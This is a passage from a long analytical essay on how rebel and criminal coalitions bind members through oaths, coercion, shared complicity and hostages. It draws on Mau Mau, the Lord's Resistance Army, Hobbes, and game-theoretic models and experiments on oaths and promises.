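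To join, a recruit paid a fee and took the oath of unity, usually in secret and often at night. Hudson-Koster (2010), in *The Making of Mau Mau*, reconstructs the ceremony largely from interviews and court records in Machakos, the home of the neighbouring Kamba people. The recruit typically walked through an arch of banana leaves, often seven times, ate meat, and repeated vows after an administrator, who chose the wording. Veterans remembered promising to keep the movement's secrets and to feed a hungry fellow member, and asking the oath to kill them if they did not. Josiah Kariuki, whose version Cultural Survival reproduces, swore to fight for the land that Europeans had taken. If he failed, he said, "May this seven kill me, May this meat kill me". (Seven was a dangerous number in local magic.)

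Kikuyu and Kamba had long used oaths of this kind to settle disputes. A Kamba litigant tapped a powerful object called a *kithitu* and asked it to "eat" him if he was lying, and his death would prove his guilt. Louis Leakey, a Kenyan-born scholar whom the Kikuyu had initiated as an elder, thought Mau Mau had corrupted the practice. *Mau Maus of the Mind* (Lonsdale 1990) summarizes his view. He thought responsible adults used to swear voluntarily, in the open and before witnesses, after their relatives had agreed, because a false oath could harm the relatives too. Mau Mau, by contrast, often swore people in under duress, in dark huts, among strangers and without asking their families. Leakey was helping the government fight the movement, but the details he objected to recur in veterans' accounts.

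Mau Mau also turned the curse from a penalty for a litigant's false statements about the past into a penalty for any future disloyalty. An honest litigant had nothing to fear, but a recruit could not know when swearing how hard it would become to stay loyal.

Those who went to fight in the forests took a second oath. Karari Njama, a guerrilla who later published a memoir, recorded seven vows, including promises to join a raid or bring in an enemy's head whenever his leaders called on him, to hand over any firearms he acquired, never to spy on his own people, and never to sell land to a white man. After each vow he asked that the soil and all its products be a curse on him if he broke it. The vow to fight specified when he had to act much more clearly than the Athenian oath against tyranny did, because it applied whenever his leaders gave an order.

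British writers claimed that these later oaths included obscene acts. In a written answer (Hansard 1955), the Colonial Secretary agreed to publish the words of two oaths but refused to publish the rituals. Lonsdale suspects that police interrogators encouraged prisoners to invent some of the worst details, though he accepts that some ceremonies included public sexual acts. Hudson-Koster suggests that breaking a taboo together bound the fighters because each would be ashamed to talk about it. This was a mild form of shared complicity, with no victim outside the group.

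### What happened to people who refused

Hudson-Koster reports that a guard at the ceremony would kill anyone who refused to swear. In January 1953 Mau Mau members broke into the house of Ganthon Gacigi, a carpenter, and Rebekah Waceke, a teacher, both devout Christians. Mbunga thinks the attackers probably wanted to make the couple take the oath and that the couple refused. The attackers strangled both parents but left their young son unharmed.

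Mau Mau's first targets were informers. Police attributed 59 killings to the movement between May and October 1952, and at least 23 of the dead had given information to the government. In May someone found two bodies in a Nairobi river, reported them to the police, and was killed soon after. Ian Henderson, a police officer in Nyeri, admitted that his colleagues were tricking witnesses into court because none would come willingly. By September more than a hundred cases over oath-taking had collapsed.

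The number of people who swore is uncertain. In *The Enemy Within*, Branch (2007) cites a church report from January 1953 and writes that perhaps 90 per cent of the local population took the oath. He warns that the figure is a poor measure of support because so many people swore under pressure. Lonsdale gives lower figures for the period before the emergency: about half of Kikuyu men on white farms and in Nairobi, and under a fifth in Kiambu, a district of the reserve. His figures came from screening teams, who had to judge whether people were telling the truth.

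In Kiambu the share more than doubled during the first five months of the emergency. By then the police and many settlers were treating every Kikuyu as a rebel, so people who expected to be beaten as members anyway had less to lose by joining. Others seem to have joined out of sympathy for the nationalist leader Jomo Kenyatta, whom the British were trying on a charge of running Mau Mau. The government's actions may therefore have brought in as many members during those months as the movement's own recruiting did.

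### Why people kept the oath

The simplest explanation is that people believed in the curse. They thought they were swearing to a power that could hear them, and that breaking the oath could harm their families too. Leakey (1954), in *The Religious Element in Mau Mau*, argued that the movement's leaders knew how much the Kikuyu needed a religion. In his view, hundreds of thousands had lost their ancestors' faith and accepted Christianity only in name. This may help to explain why many people welcomed Mau Mau as a new creed, but it doesn't easily explain why they would have feared a curse from the old one.

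*Mau Mau oathing rituals and political ideology in Kenya*, an anthropological article from 1990, argues that the oaths recruited people mainly by giving them a political cause, and that "land" and "freedom" worked as slogans because they were ambiguous. An evicted tenant and a jobless clerk in Nairobi could both swear to them while picturing different things.

A letter that Francis Gatheru, a Kikuyu opponent of Mau Mau, wrote to a local newspaper in 1954 supports this. He said that most people had sworn mainly because the movement promised "freedom, land and every good thing we wished to have", not because of force or fear of supernatural punishment. His admission deserves some weight because it would have suited his side better to say that everyone had been a victim.

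The third explanation is fear of other people. George Erskine, the British commander, saw nothing mysterious about the oath. He thought the movement forced everyone to swear because it needed everyone to act together. Lonsdale writes that many Kikuyu criticized Mau Mau among themselves, but that most cared too much for their community or their own lives to betray the movement to outsiders. Europeans mistook this silence for tribal unity.

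These explanations are compatible, and each was surely true of some people. But the oath was far better at keeping people quiet than at making them fight. Settlers believed that all their Kikuyu servants had sworn, yet very few servants killed their employers. In 1953 officials screened the Kikuyu still working on farms in the Rift Valley and found that 95 per cent had taken an oath, but let 80 per cent stay at work. Keeping a secret is easy when your neighbours would punish you for telling it. Attacking an employer could get a person hanged, so a frightened swearer had every reason to put it off.

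Belief in the curse also doesn't explain well when people changed sides, because anyone who feared supernatural death should have feared it as much in 1954 as in 1952. Most people changed sides roughly when their neighbours had become less dangerous or the government was offering land, which is what we would expect if they had feared the neighbours or wanted land.

### How people who had sworn became loyalists

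The British called the Africans who supported them loyalists. Many belonged to the Home Guard, a militia that grew to more than 20,000 men. Most of its Kikuyu units included many former Mau Mau members. The militia killed more Mau Mau than any other part of the government's forces. Branch finds that most Kikuyu, Embu and Meru were on both sides at one time or another, and some were on both at once. Some Home Guards gave the guerrillas lodging.

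In Kangema, part of Fort Hall district, up to 30 per cent of the Home Guard were conscripts, and elsewhere officials enlisted known Mau Mau supporters to watch them. A district officer wrote that the conscripts had become "so thoroughly implicated" with the government that they could not realistically leave. The British were also using shared complicity to bind people who had already sworn to the other side.

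Mau Mau's violence drove others away. Kariuki Kiruma joined the Home Guard after the movement killed his brother. Between April and August 1953 the guerrillas tried hard to destroy this new militia. Later that year the army began pushing them away from their home villages, and they took more from civilians to survive. Killing suspected traitors had helped keep people silent in 1952, but each killing also left relatives who wanted revenge.

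The rewards for loyalists were poor at first. In late 1953 the government offered better rations, school fees, and exemption from a special tax. Officials valued the package at 15 shillings a month, half of what a labourer on a government work gang could in theory earn. Mau Mau supporters told the Home Guards, "You work for nothing". The rewards improved greatly as the war went on. Loyalists got trading licences, jobs, and help with terracing their land. The government also let them control much of the process when it redrew farm boundaries.

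Above all, people changed their minds about who would win. In April 1954 the army sealed off Nairobi, the guerrillas' main source of supplies, and screened its roughly 50,000 Kikuyu, Embu and Meru. It detained 24,100 and sent 6,150 back to the reserves. In June a captured fighter said many people who had taken the oath now thought loyalism was a better way to achieve Mau Mau's aims, because they expected the government to reward them with land. Some former soldiers had seen British firepower in the Second World War. One loyalist asked how Mau Mau could beat an army that had fought Germany and Japan.

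The government also moved much of the rural population into fortified villages around Home Guard posts. This protected loyalists but in practice imprisoned the other villagers. Branch describes murder, theft, widespread rape, and torture during interrogation by Home Guards and other members of the security forces. Under these conditions, only the most committed could keep feeding the guerrillas.

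In the earlier numerical model, only a victorious coalition could punish defectors. Mau Mau could punish them without winning the war, because it needed only a few armed men who could reach a defector's house at night. This made the threat much stronger in 1952 than it would have been if it had depended on victory. But because the threat depended on access to the house, the British could remove it village by village, with barbed wire and a guard post, long before the war ended.

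Gatheru had an argument for changing sides as well as a motive. People had promised to help Mau Mau in return for land and freedom, he wrote, and had got the opposite, so why "shouldn't we do the contrary of what we promised?" This is a weak reading of the oath, because it set no deadline and asked God or the soil to punish anyone who gave up. But it must have appealed to people already looking for a way out.

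His letter also points to a weakness in a coalition that relies on a broad promise. "Land and freedom" drew in people who wanted different things, and the British could offer some of those things too. Many loyalists still wanted to own land and be their own masters, but had decided that the British were more likely to let them.

### Cleansing ceremonies

People who believed in the curse needed a cleansing ceremony as well as an argument. D. M. Mulwa, a Kamba veteran, said he had to stay at another member's home on his first night back while his mother looked for someone to cleanse him. In these ceremonies, a specialist splashed the person with *ng'ondu*, a purifying mixture of water, plants and sometimes animal parts. Another veteran, P. Musuo, remembered the cleanser passing it over him from head to foot and announcing that he had removed "all the evil things of the Mau Mau".

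Villages used the ceremony to make it safe for a family to take someone back. Chiefs and officials turned it into a counter-oath. Chiefs required Home Guard recruits to confess in public and swear a traditional oath of cleansing. A believer could then stop fearing the curse, and the whole village knew from his confession that he had changed sides. The second effect probably mattered more to the government, because a man who had publicly denounced Mau Mau had burned his bridges with it, whether or not he had ever believed in the oath.

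In Machakos, British administrators hired Kamba ritual experts to cleanse migrants from Nairobi suspected of having taken an oath. *If You can't Beat Them, Join Them* (2006) describes this as a break with the government's long-standing practice of not fighting supernatural threats by supernatural means. Using the ritual experts also left officials dependent on local chiefs, who understood the ceremonies and could decide their meaning.

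The churches offered a Christian version of the cleansing ceremony. A minister asked former members whether they repented of their oaths and would "renounce these oaths and put them from you forever". Hudson-Koster doubts that this satisfied many people who feared a traditional curse. Others refused any cleansing because they thought nothing could remove the oath or did not believe they had done wrong. *Mau Mau Oath Purification* (2022) says that most people who had sworn never went through a cleansing, so the ceremonies can explain at most part of the movement's collapse.

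Many of those cleansings were as coerced as the oaths. Muteti Manyi said that Mau Mau forced him to swear, and that when he gave himself up, the police kept him and others behind barbed wire until they took the cleansing oath. A local chief confirmed that nobody could leave the camp before taking it. If the first oath did not count because it was forced, it is hard to see why the second did. The fence and the guards probably did more to control his conduct than the ceremony did.

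### Whether a forced oath binds

A voluntary oath is evidence about the person who takes it. Suppose a village has 100 adults and 60 of them support the rebels. If only supporters swear, the rebels can trust anyone who has sworn. If armed men make everyone swear and kill the two who refuse, 60 of the remaining 98, or 61 per cent, are supporters. The rebels have learned almost nothing about whom to trust, and they have frightened the survivors.

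A forced oath can still keep people silent. Each villager knows that the others have sworn too and may fear what they will do to an informer. Someone who has taken an illegal oath may also fear being punished for it if they go to the police, though this danger is real only if the government punishes people who were forced to swear.

The same chief said he cleansed people who had sworn under duress and sent willing swearers to detectives. This was a sensible way to let people leave, because reluctant members could confess safely while committed ones remained in danger. It also gave everyone a reason to say they had been forced, so historians should read such claims with some suspicion, especially in court records. Richard Ingoldsby had similarly told Parliament that he was forced to sign Charles I's death warrant.

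A curse could make it matter less whether people swore freely or were forced. If people think the curse works automatically on anyone who has said the words and eaten the meat, they will expect it to work on those who were forced too. Older practice seems to have avoided this problem by requiring consent. Mau Mau dropped that requirement but kept the curse, and so exposed people to a punishment they had never agreed to risk.

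The strongest commitment came from people who had chosen to fight. Lonsdale says Kikuyu themselves used the name Mau Mau only for the minority who had taken the second oath. After his capture, a guerrilla leader known as General China told his interrogator that he wanted only to explain his politics to the colony's legislature and then walk to the gallows. Years later, some detainees still refused to work because they saw themselves as political prisoners and thought obeying would mean admitting guilt. In 1959, guards at Hola camp beat eleven of them to death. The first oath, which nearly everyone took, had not produced comparable resolve, but we cannot credit the second oath with it, because those who took it were already willing to fight.

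### What Goebbels wrote about burned bridges

On 2 March 1943, a month after the German surrender at Stalingrad, the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels described in his diary a conversation with Hermann Göring about what would happen to them if Germany lost. He wrote that the regime had committed itself so far on "the Jewish question" that there was no escape, and that this was a good thing. He added that experience showed that a movement and a people "who have burned their bridges" fight with much greater determination than those who can still retreat.

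This wording is from Louis Lochner's 1948 English edition. Lochner translated the German word *vorbehaltloser* as "with much greater determination", but it is closer to "with fewer reservations". Goebbels was claiming that people who cannot retreat stop holding back, which is slightly different from saying that they become braver.

The bridge-burning act was the murder of Europe's Jews, who were not parties to any bargain between the regime and its followers. The regime was committing the murders for other reasons, but Goebbels noticed that they could also bind Germans to it, and this pleased him.

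Goebbels was right that he had left himself no way to turn back, and in May 1945 he and his wife killed their six children and then themselves. But he was wrong to think he had done the same to the whole German people. In April 1945 more than 300,000 German soldiers surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr, while others in the east fought on or fled west to avoid capture by the Soviet army. Both groups served the same regime and shared whatever guilt came with that, but they expected different treatment from their captors.

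The Allies had also tried to separate the guilty from the rest. In their Moscow Declaration of 1943, they promised to hunt down those responsible for atrocities and warned Germans who had not yet killed innocent people not to join the guilty. This gave those Germans a reason to refuse criminal orders, and a threat to punish all Germans equally would have removed that reason.

### Recruits whom armies forced to kill

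The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) fought the Ugandan government from the late 1980s. Its leader, Joseph Kony, had little support among the Acholi people of northern Uganda, whom he claimed to represent, so his fighters kidnapped tens of thousands of recruits, many of them children. For *The Consequences of Child Soldiering* (2010), Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan surveyed 741 young men in the region, 462 of whom had been abducted. About two thirds of the abducted said that the rebels had forced them to commit a crime or an act of violence. A fifth had killed under orders, and some of their victims were their own relatives.

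The researchers' interviews suggest several reasons for this. Killing made recruits less afraid to kill again, and it terrified those who watched. It also convinced many recruits that their families and neighbours would never take them back. Commanders also told recruits that government soldiers would kill anyone who escaped.

Even so, most of the abductees who came home had escaped. Uganda passed an amnesty law in 2000, and about 13,000 former LRA members eventually used it. Many Acholi families welcomed a returning son or daughter by having them step on an egg. Like the Kenyan cleansings, this ceremony let a household accept someone who might have done terrible things.

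Surveys provide surprisingly good evidence of what happened to abductees who returned. In *Civil War, Reintegration, and Gender in Northern Uganda*, Annan, Blattman and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 600 young women and found that most who returned had reintegrated socially, and that hostility towards former abductees was low. In *From Violence to Voting* (2009), Blattman found that abducted men were about a quarter more likely to vote than similar men who had not been abducted, and about twice as likely to be community leaders, which suggests that their neighbours did not shun them. Many former abductees still suffered from what they had seen and done, and the men had lost schooling and work. The surveys also missed anyone who had died in captivity or had stayed with the rebels because they expected rejection.

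Sierra Leone had a similar war from 1991 to 2002. The main rebel army, the Revolutionary United Front, recruited mostly by abduction and became notorious for cutting off civilians' hands. Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein (2007), in *Demobilization and Reintegration*, surveyed 1,043 former fighters from all sides, and most reported little trouble gaining acceptance. The best predictor of trouble was having served in a unit that was especially abusive to civilians. So atrocities did make it harder to go home, but they kept out far fewer people than the commanders would have wanted.

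A commander who wants to keep recruits by shared complicity can rely on a road that really is closed, or on a belief that it is. Suppose a captive values a safe return home at 10, being killed on return at −50, and staying with the rebels at −10. If q is the chance of being killed, returning is worth 10 − 60q, so the captive should try to escape if q is below one third. Suppose the true chance is 5 per cent and the rebels have persuaded the captive that it is 50 per cent. Returning is then worth 7 but seems to be worth −20, and the captive stays. The danger of being caught while escaping would lower both values, but would not change the point. (The numbers are invented.)

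A bond that rests on a false belief can fail without any change in policy once a captive hears the truth from someone credible. Radio stations in the region broadcast appeals from former fighters and from relatives of people still with the LRA. In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes estimated the effects of these broadcasts using differences in where hills block the signal. They found that the messages increased defections and reduced killings. If fighters really could not return safely, it would be much harder to persuade them by radio, since the opponent would first have to change how it treats people who return.

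These methods also depend on harming people who have agreed to nothing. Forcing a captive to kill a neighbour is murder, and it's a second crime against the captive, who may carry the guilt for life. Killing a couple for refusing an oath also harms people who have agreed to nothing, though on a smaller scale. Even a cause as strong as the Kikuyu claim to land does not justify either. There is also little sign that the cruelty produced lasting loyalty. People left when they could, and those who stayed were often too frightened or too young to know that they could leave.

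A few of the LRA's leaders, however, could no longer return without facing prosecution. In 2005 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Kony and four of his commanders, and Uganda's amnesty could not protect them from the court. Kony later refused to sign a peace agreement, citing the warrants among his objections. One of the four commanders, Dominic Ongwen, had been about nine when the LRA kidnapped him on his way to school. He gave himself up in 2015. The court convicted him of 61 crimes and, taking his abduction into account, sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

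## Theory and experiments since 1960: when oaths and hostages work

Rebels have bound one another with curses, signatures and murders, but it is hard to tell how much these bonds achieved, because many participants would have stayed loyal anyway. Since about 1960, social scientists have studied this problem with mathematical models and with experiments that randomly assign people to take an oath. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had already raised the basic doubt in 1651, while England was still arguing about the Engagement.

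### What an oath adds

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "the oath adds nothing to the obligation" (*Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Standard Ebooks text). He argued that a lawful promise binds in the sight of God without an oath, and that swearing cannot make an unlawful promise bind.

Hobbes still thought an oath could change what people do, though people quote him to show that oaths are empty. He believed that people keep their word out of either fear of the consequences or pride, and that such pride was too rare to rely on. In his view, most people fear other people more than they fear God, but in a civil war nobody knows who will be able to punish whom until someone wins. Fear of God is then the only thing left to strengthen a promise, so the most that two people can do is make each other swear by the God they fear. This is a good explanation of why rebels swear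 oaths.

Hobbes's other rules would have caused problems for rebels. He thought that where no government stands over both parties, any reasonable new suspicion voids a promise of future help, so the first credible rumour of desertion might release everyone. He also held that a promise made out of fear is binding unless the law forbids keeping it, and that an earlier promise cancels a later one. Under these rules, a forced oath could bind people and a later counter-oath could not release them.

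The law professor Ethan Leib gives oaths more credit, arguing in *Contract as Vow or Oath* (2024) that an oath differs from an ordinary promise because it comes with a penalty and an authority to impose it. In Song-dynasty China, for example, "blood brothers" swore to share any future riches and expected heaven to punish anyone who did not. Hobbes could have accepted most of this argument, since he also thought people swore oaths to add a fear of punishment.

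Hobbes would have had more trouble answering the point, made in an essay in The Immanent Frame, that a soldier who renounces his oath gives up his identity as a soldier. Even someone who fears neither God nor the police can feel that loss. Wanting to avoid it resembles the pride that Hobbes thought too rare to matter, so the disagreement is partly about how many people will keep a promise when nobody would punish them for breaking it, which experiments can measure.

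The same essay describes a less obvious way out of an oath, which is to decide for oneself, case by case, what it requires. Leib describes a related problem in Jewish law. The rabbis recognized so many grounds for cancelling a vow, including duress and events beyond a person's control, that they came to discourage people from studying the subject. They worried that people who knew the exceptions would take their vows less seriously.

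### Posting a hostage

A more reliable method is for people to hand over something they will lose if they break their word. Game theorists call this posting a hostage, though the hostage is usually money or property. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. The employer can now invest in training him with less fear that he will leave, because leaving would mean moving again.

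The basic condition is that the forfeit must be worth more to the person who posts it than they would gain by betrayal. A prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Suppose the police have separately approached two members of an underground cell. Each must choose whether to stay loyal or inform, and the numbers (which are invented) give one member's payoff:

| What the two members do | No forfeit | Forfeit of 6 | Forfeit of 8 |
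|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay loyal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| This member informs, the other stays loyal | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| This member stays loyal, the other informs | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Both inform | 2 | −4 | −6 |

Without a forfeit, each member does better by informing whatever the other does, so both inform and get 2 each instead of the 10 they would get if both stayed loyal. A forfeit of 6 exceeds the 5 that a member would gain by informing on a loyal colleague, so two members who trust each other will stay loyal. But a member who expects the other to inform still does better by informing, which yields −4 instead of −5. Only a forfeit of more than 7 keeps a member loyal whatever they expect, so a coalition that posts moderate hostages still needs its members to trust one another.

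Even with a forfeit of 8, a loyal member ends up with −5 if the other informs anyway, perhaps in a panic, so a cautious person might refuse to join. But if the forfeit goes to the betrayed member, that member ends up with 3, which is better than the 2 each would have got without hostages.

Real people seem to care about both considerations. In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) tested the theory in several experiments. The results supported its prediction that people cooperate when the hostages make it in each person's interest to do so, and also the idea that people choose the option with the least bad worst case. Reviewing these and later experiments, Raub concludes that compensating the victim strongly affects trust and cooperation.

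Revolutionary coalitions have rarely offered this kind of compensation. When a regicide changed sides, his former colleagues got nothing from his disgrace. A coalition that wanted cautious people to join might do better to hold deposits from its members and pay a defector's deposit to the families of those he betrayed.

Raub shows that if people can lose their hostage through bad luck, there is a limit to how much they should be willing to post. Suppose the cell demands a forfeit of 100 and wrongly takes it from one loyal member in ten. Staying loyal is then worth 10 minus an expected loss of 10, which is zero, and both members would do better posting no hostages and betraying each other. A coalition with poor evidence about who has defected should therefore be wary of severe penalties.

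Posting a hostage can also show who is reliable, if reliable people have less to lose by it. An employee who expects an offer from another city has more to lose by buying a house than one who expects no offers. The purchase therefore gives the employer some evidence that the buyer doesn't expect to leave, even if owning a house wouldn't be enough to keep someone who had an offer. But the buyer may be staying because he has nowhere else to go rather than because he is devoted to the firm.

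The holder of a hostage can also misjudge its value. In twelfth-century England, King Stephen was besieging one of John Marshall's castles and agreed to a truce, taking John's second son, William, as a hostage. John used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. According to Friedman's *The Hostage Problem*, when Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat, and William survived. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the hostage, and perhaps also his own willingness to kill him.

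### Secrets as hostages

Criminals need hostages more than most people do, because they cannot take one another to court. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes how they use compromising information as hostages. Partners may tell each other about their past crimes, much as the prisoner in Schelling's kidnapping example could confess to his captor. Rings that trade in images of child abuse have demanded such images from newcomers. Supplying them incriminates the newcomer and makes it less likely that he is a police officer.

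A secret given as a hostage is easier to hold than a prisoner, and nobody can rescue it. But the person who gave it can never be sure of getting it back, since the holder can remember it or keep a copy. The threat to reveal it is also weak if revealing it would send the holder to prison too.

Sharing more secrets can put a group at greater risk when its opponent runs the courts. If each of ten conspirators knows enough to convict the other nine, an offer of immunity like the one in Athens lets any of them escape punishment by testifying against the rest. A group that expects such an offer would be safer if its members knew less about one another.

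### Demands that close off other ways of life

Some groups reduce the temptation to leave by making their members less suited to life elsewhere. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed an explanation for why strict religious groups impose odd clothing, dietary rules and bans on ordinary pleasures. Such demands put off people who want the group's help without contributing. They also make outside activities harder or less rewarding for those who stay, who therefore put more into the group. Economists call this the club model because it treats the group as a club that provides services only to its members.

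Another economist, Eli Berman, applied the model to militias. Many of these groups run schools, clinics and welfare funds, and he argued that their main problem is finding members who won't betray them. Suppose the group's services are worth 10 to a member, an ordinary life outside is worth 8, and the police would pay 5 for information. He would get 13 by informing and leaving, which beats the 10 he gets by staying, so he informs. If he had spent his youth on religious study that no employer values, his outside life might be worth only 3. Informing would then get him only 8, so he would stay.

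Berman and the political scientist David Laitin tested this in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008), using data on terrorist attacks and insurgencies over half a century. They found that attacks by radical religious groups that provided social services were more lethal than attacks by other groups with similar aims and theologies. They were also more likely to be suicide attacks, which a single informer can easily ruin. The model predicts both results, but a group that can run a hospital may also be better funded and organized, and so better at planning attacks.

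The model also suggests a peaceful way to weaken such groups. If the government in the example provided decent schools and clinics to everyone, raising the value of life outside the group from 3 to 6, the member would get 11 by informing and would leave. The British did something like this in Kenya when they gave loyalists land and trading licences, although they also used a good deal of violence.

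The obvious drawback of using this method to hold a coalition together is that it makes life worse for members who leave, including those with good reasons to leave. A group that educates children so narrowly that they cannot earn a living elsewhere also binds people who never agreed to be bound.

### Voting for a dangerous protest

An underground party can learn something about its members' intentions by holding a vote, without asking for sacrifices. Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Wantchekon (2009), in *Underground Insurgency and Democratic Revolution*, model a party that must choose between a mass protest in the city and a guerrilla war in the countryside. If a majority votes for the protest, each member then decides whether to turn up. Protesters face severe punishment if the protest fails, and it is likely to fail if few come. So without a vote, two outcomes are stable, one in which everyone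 comes and one in which nobody does.

The vote can rule out the second outcome. For a member who plans to stay at home, voting for the protest is never better than voting for the guerrilla war, and sometimes worse, because a failed protest would weaken the party and make that war harder to win. If everyone understands this, members can infer from a majority for the protest that their colleagues intend to come.

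But Cabrales and colleagues assume that members who stay at home gain nothing if the protest succeeds. If they could still expect a post in the new government, or enjoy living under it, a coward might do best to vote yes and let others take the risk. A police agent might also vote yes, to get the others arrested. To rely on the vote, a coalition would need to know afterwards who had come to the protest and reserve some reward for them.

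### Oaths as experimental treatments

None of these models shows whether swearing an oath itself has any effect. Researchers can test this by asking a randomly chosen group to take an oath and comparing it with a group that does not. Random assignment avoids the selection problem with the American signers, whose colonies had replaced doubtful delegates before the signing.

*Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2018), by the economist Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a coalition's problem. Pairs of people played a game for money in which they did best by trusting each other, and one player could send the other a message beforehand. In one version, all players first signed a voluntary oath to tell the truth. The oath raised successful coordination by nearly 50 per cent. Senders were more truthful, and receivers were more willing to believe them.

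This result is encouraging for using oaths to create common knowledge. The players had promised only to be honest, but honesty was enough to make their statements of intention useful. However, the sums were small, and neither player had much reason to want the other to fail.

Oaths also have some effect when lying pays. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet and colleagues gave people money for lying and varied how plainly the instructions described it. When the instructions explicitly called it lying, the oath halved the number of false statements. The effect was weaker when the wording was neutral. An oath may work best when people cannot easily tell themselves that their betrayal is something else.

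The largest comparison is *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2025), by the psychologist Janis Zickfeld and colleagues. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they earned money, reported their income and could keep more by evading tax. Most participants first took one of 21 oaths, and the rest took none. Ten oaths clearly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. Because people were paying most of the tax anyway, the 8.5-point gain nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor ordinary people could predict which oaths would work best.

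So Hobbes was somewhat too pessimistic about people who swear without fearing punishment. An effect of a few points would not save a coalition that most members wanted to leave, but it might matter to one near a tipping point. In the earlier example of a hundred members with different bonds, the departure of 15 was enough to make the rest leave too, and an oath that kept eight of those 15 could have prevented that. But the effect of an oath about tax in an online game may not carry over to loyalty. The results were also unpredictable, so a drafter's own sense of which words are stirring may be a poor guide to which pledges will work.

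Several experiments have varied how firmly a promise binds. In 1994 the psychologists Xiao-Ping Chen and Samuel Komorita studied a public goods game, in which group members could pledge a contribution before deciding how much of their own money to give to a fund that benefits everyone. According to *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020), pledging increased cooperation by an amount that depended on how far the pledge committed people, and cooperation was good when the pledge was binding. This is less surprising than the result for oaths, because a binding pledge limits people's freedom to cheat and an oath doesn't.

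### Cheating together

Shared complicity is harder to study, because researchers can't ethically have participants commit a serious crime together. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi tested a milder form in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). One person rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each person received that number in euros, so a pair of sixes earned them €6 each. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time, but these pairs reported matches about 82 per cent of the time.

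People cheated more when they and a partner gained equally than when they reported alone or when only the partner benefited. It seems easy to draw people into minor wrongdoing when they can tell themselves they are helping someone. This may help explain how plotters persuade hesitant members to take part in a first offence.

The players in this experiment cooperated because cheating paid both of them at the time. The experiment does not show whether having cheated together would keep them loyal to each other afterwards, because nobody asked them to protect each other from an investigator or offered one of them money to report the other.

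### When reputation makes promises pay

Experiments usually last about an hour, so researchers use evolutionary models to study whether keeping promises could survive in a population over many encounters. In these models, simulated players copy strategies that earn more. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, simulate 100 players who meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before each game, the two players can publicly promise to cooperate, for a fee. Afterwards, everyone judges only those who promised. They gain trust if they cooperated and lose it if they cheated.

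In most conditions, the most successful strategy was to make promises only with trusted players, keep those promises, and cooperate with nobody else. In populations where everyone initially cheated and nobody promised, cooperation usually rose above 70 per cent if the benefit of being helped exceeded the cost of helping plus the fee.

Fakers also returned when nearly everyone kept their word. Players who made promises to anyone then did slightly better than careful ones, because they never turned away an honest partner by mistake. As these trusting players multiplied, fakers could exploit them. Fakers became more common when the benefits were high compared with the fee. In a friendly group, a promise with a low fee may therefore be less safe than it looks, and a coalition should keep checking people's conduct even after years without trouble.

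Krellner and Han assume that everyone knows who has promised, and that players will need new partners. Both assumptions are more realistic for a village or a profession than for a conspiracy. A defector who expects the opponent to win and reward him may never need his old colleagues' trust again.

Penalties and rewards can take the place of reputation. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, compares rewarding people who keep a promise with penalizing those who break one, at the same cost per person. In his main example, with a budget of 2, rewards sustain promise-keeping until the shared cost of making an agreement reaches 6, while penalties stop working at a cost of 2. Penalties fail sooner because they fall only on people who promised, so anyone who dislikes the risk can refuse to promise. Spending part of the budget on rewarding people simply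 for joining the agreement often helped too, especially when the rest went to penalties.

This result is useful for a voluntary coalition, which cannot kill people who refuse its oath the way Mau Mau did, and should not want to. But if almost everyone keeps the promise, the coalition has to reward almost everyone. A losing coalition has little to give, and some of its rewards, such as posts in a future government, depend on winning.

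Members may also face unequal risks. Ogbo and colleagues model agreements in which one party gets the better role and compensates the other. Suppose the better role is worth 10 and the worse one 4, and the person who takes the better role pays 2 to set up the agreement. If that person then pays the other 2, both end up with 6. In a conspiracy, the person who carries the letters might reasonably want similar compensation from the person who writes them.

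### Leaving without betraying anyone

In most of these models a player must either cooperate or cheat, but real coalition members can often walk away. Song and Han (2025) add this option in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, two who cheat get nothing, and if either leaves, both get a fixed amount between 0 and 1.

The option to leave made people more willing to promise but did not make them cooperate. Many promised and then left, and once promising had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero. If signers can leave without penalty, a long list of signatures may therefore be a poor predictor of how many will still be there when they are needed.

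Song and Han then tried two kinds of reward. A strict rule rewarded only those who promised and then cooperated, while a flexible rule also rewarded those who promised and then left. Both could produce cooperation, but the flexible rule attracted people who promised, collected the reward and left. Making it more attractive to leave increased their number. Under the strict rule, the same change mainly hurt those who had planned to promise and cheat, and people who kept their word remained common.

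The flexible rule sometimes made the population better off overall, when leaving was valuable and there was little money for rewards. The better rule for a coalition depends on what it needs from its members. If it only needs them not to help the opponent, letting them leave quietly may do no harm. But a pledge that anyone can honour by going home is nearly useless to a coalition that needs its members to act, for example by defending a town or turning up to a protest.

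### An opponent who can bid

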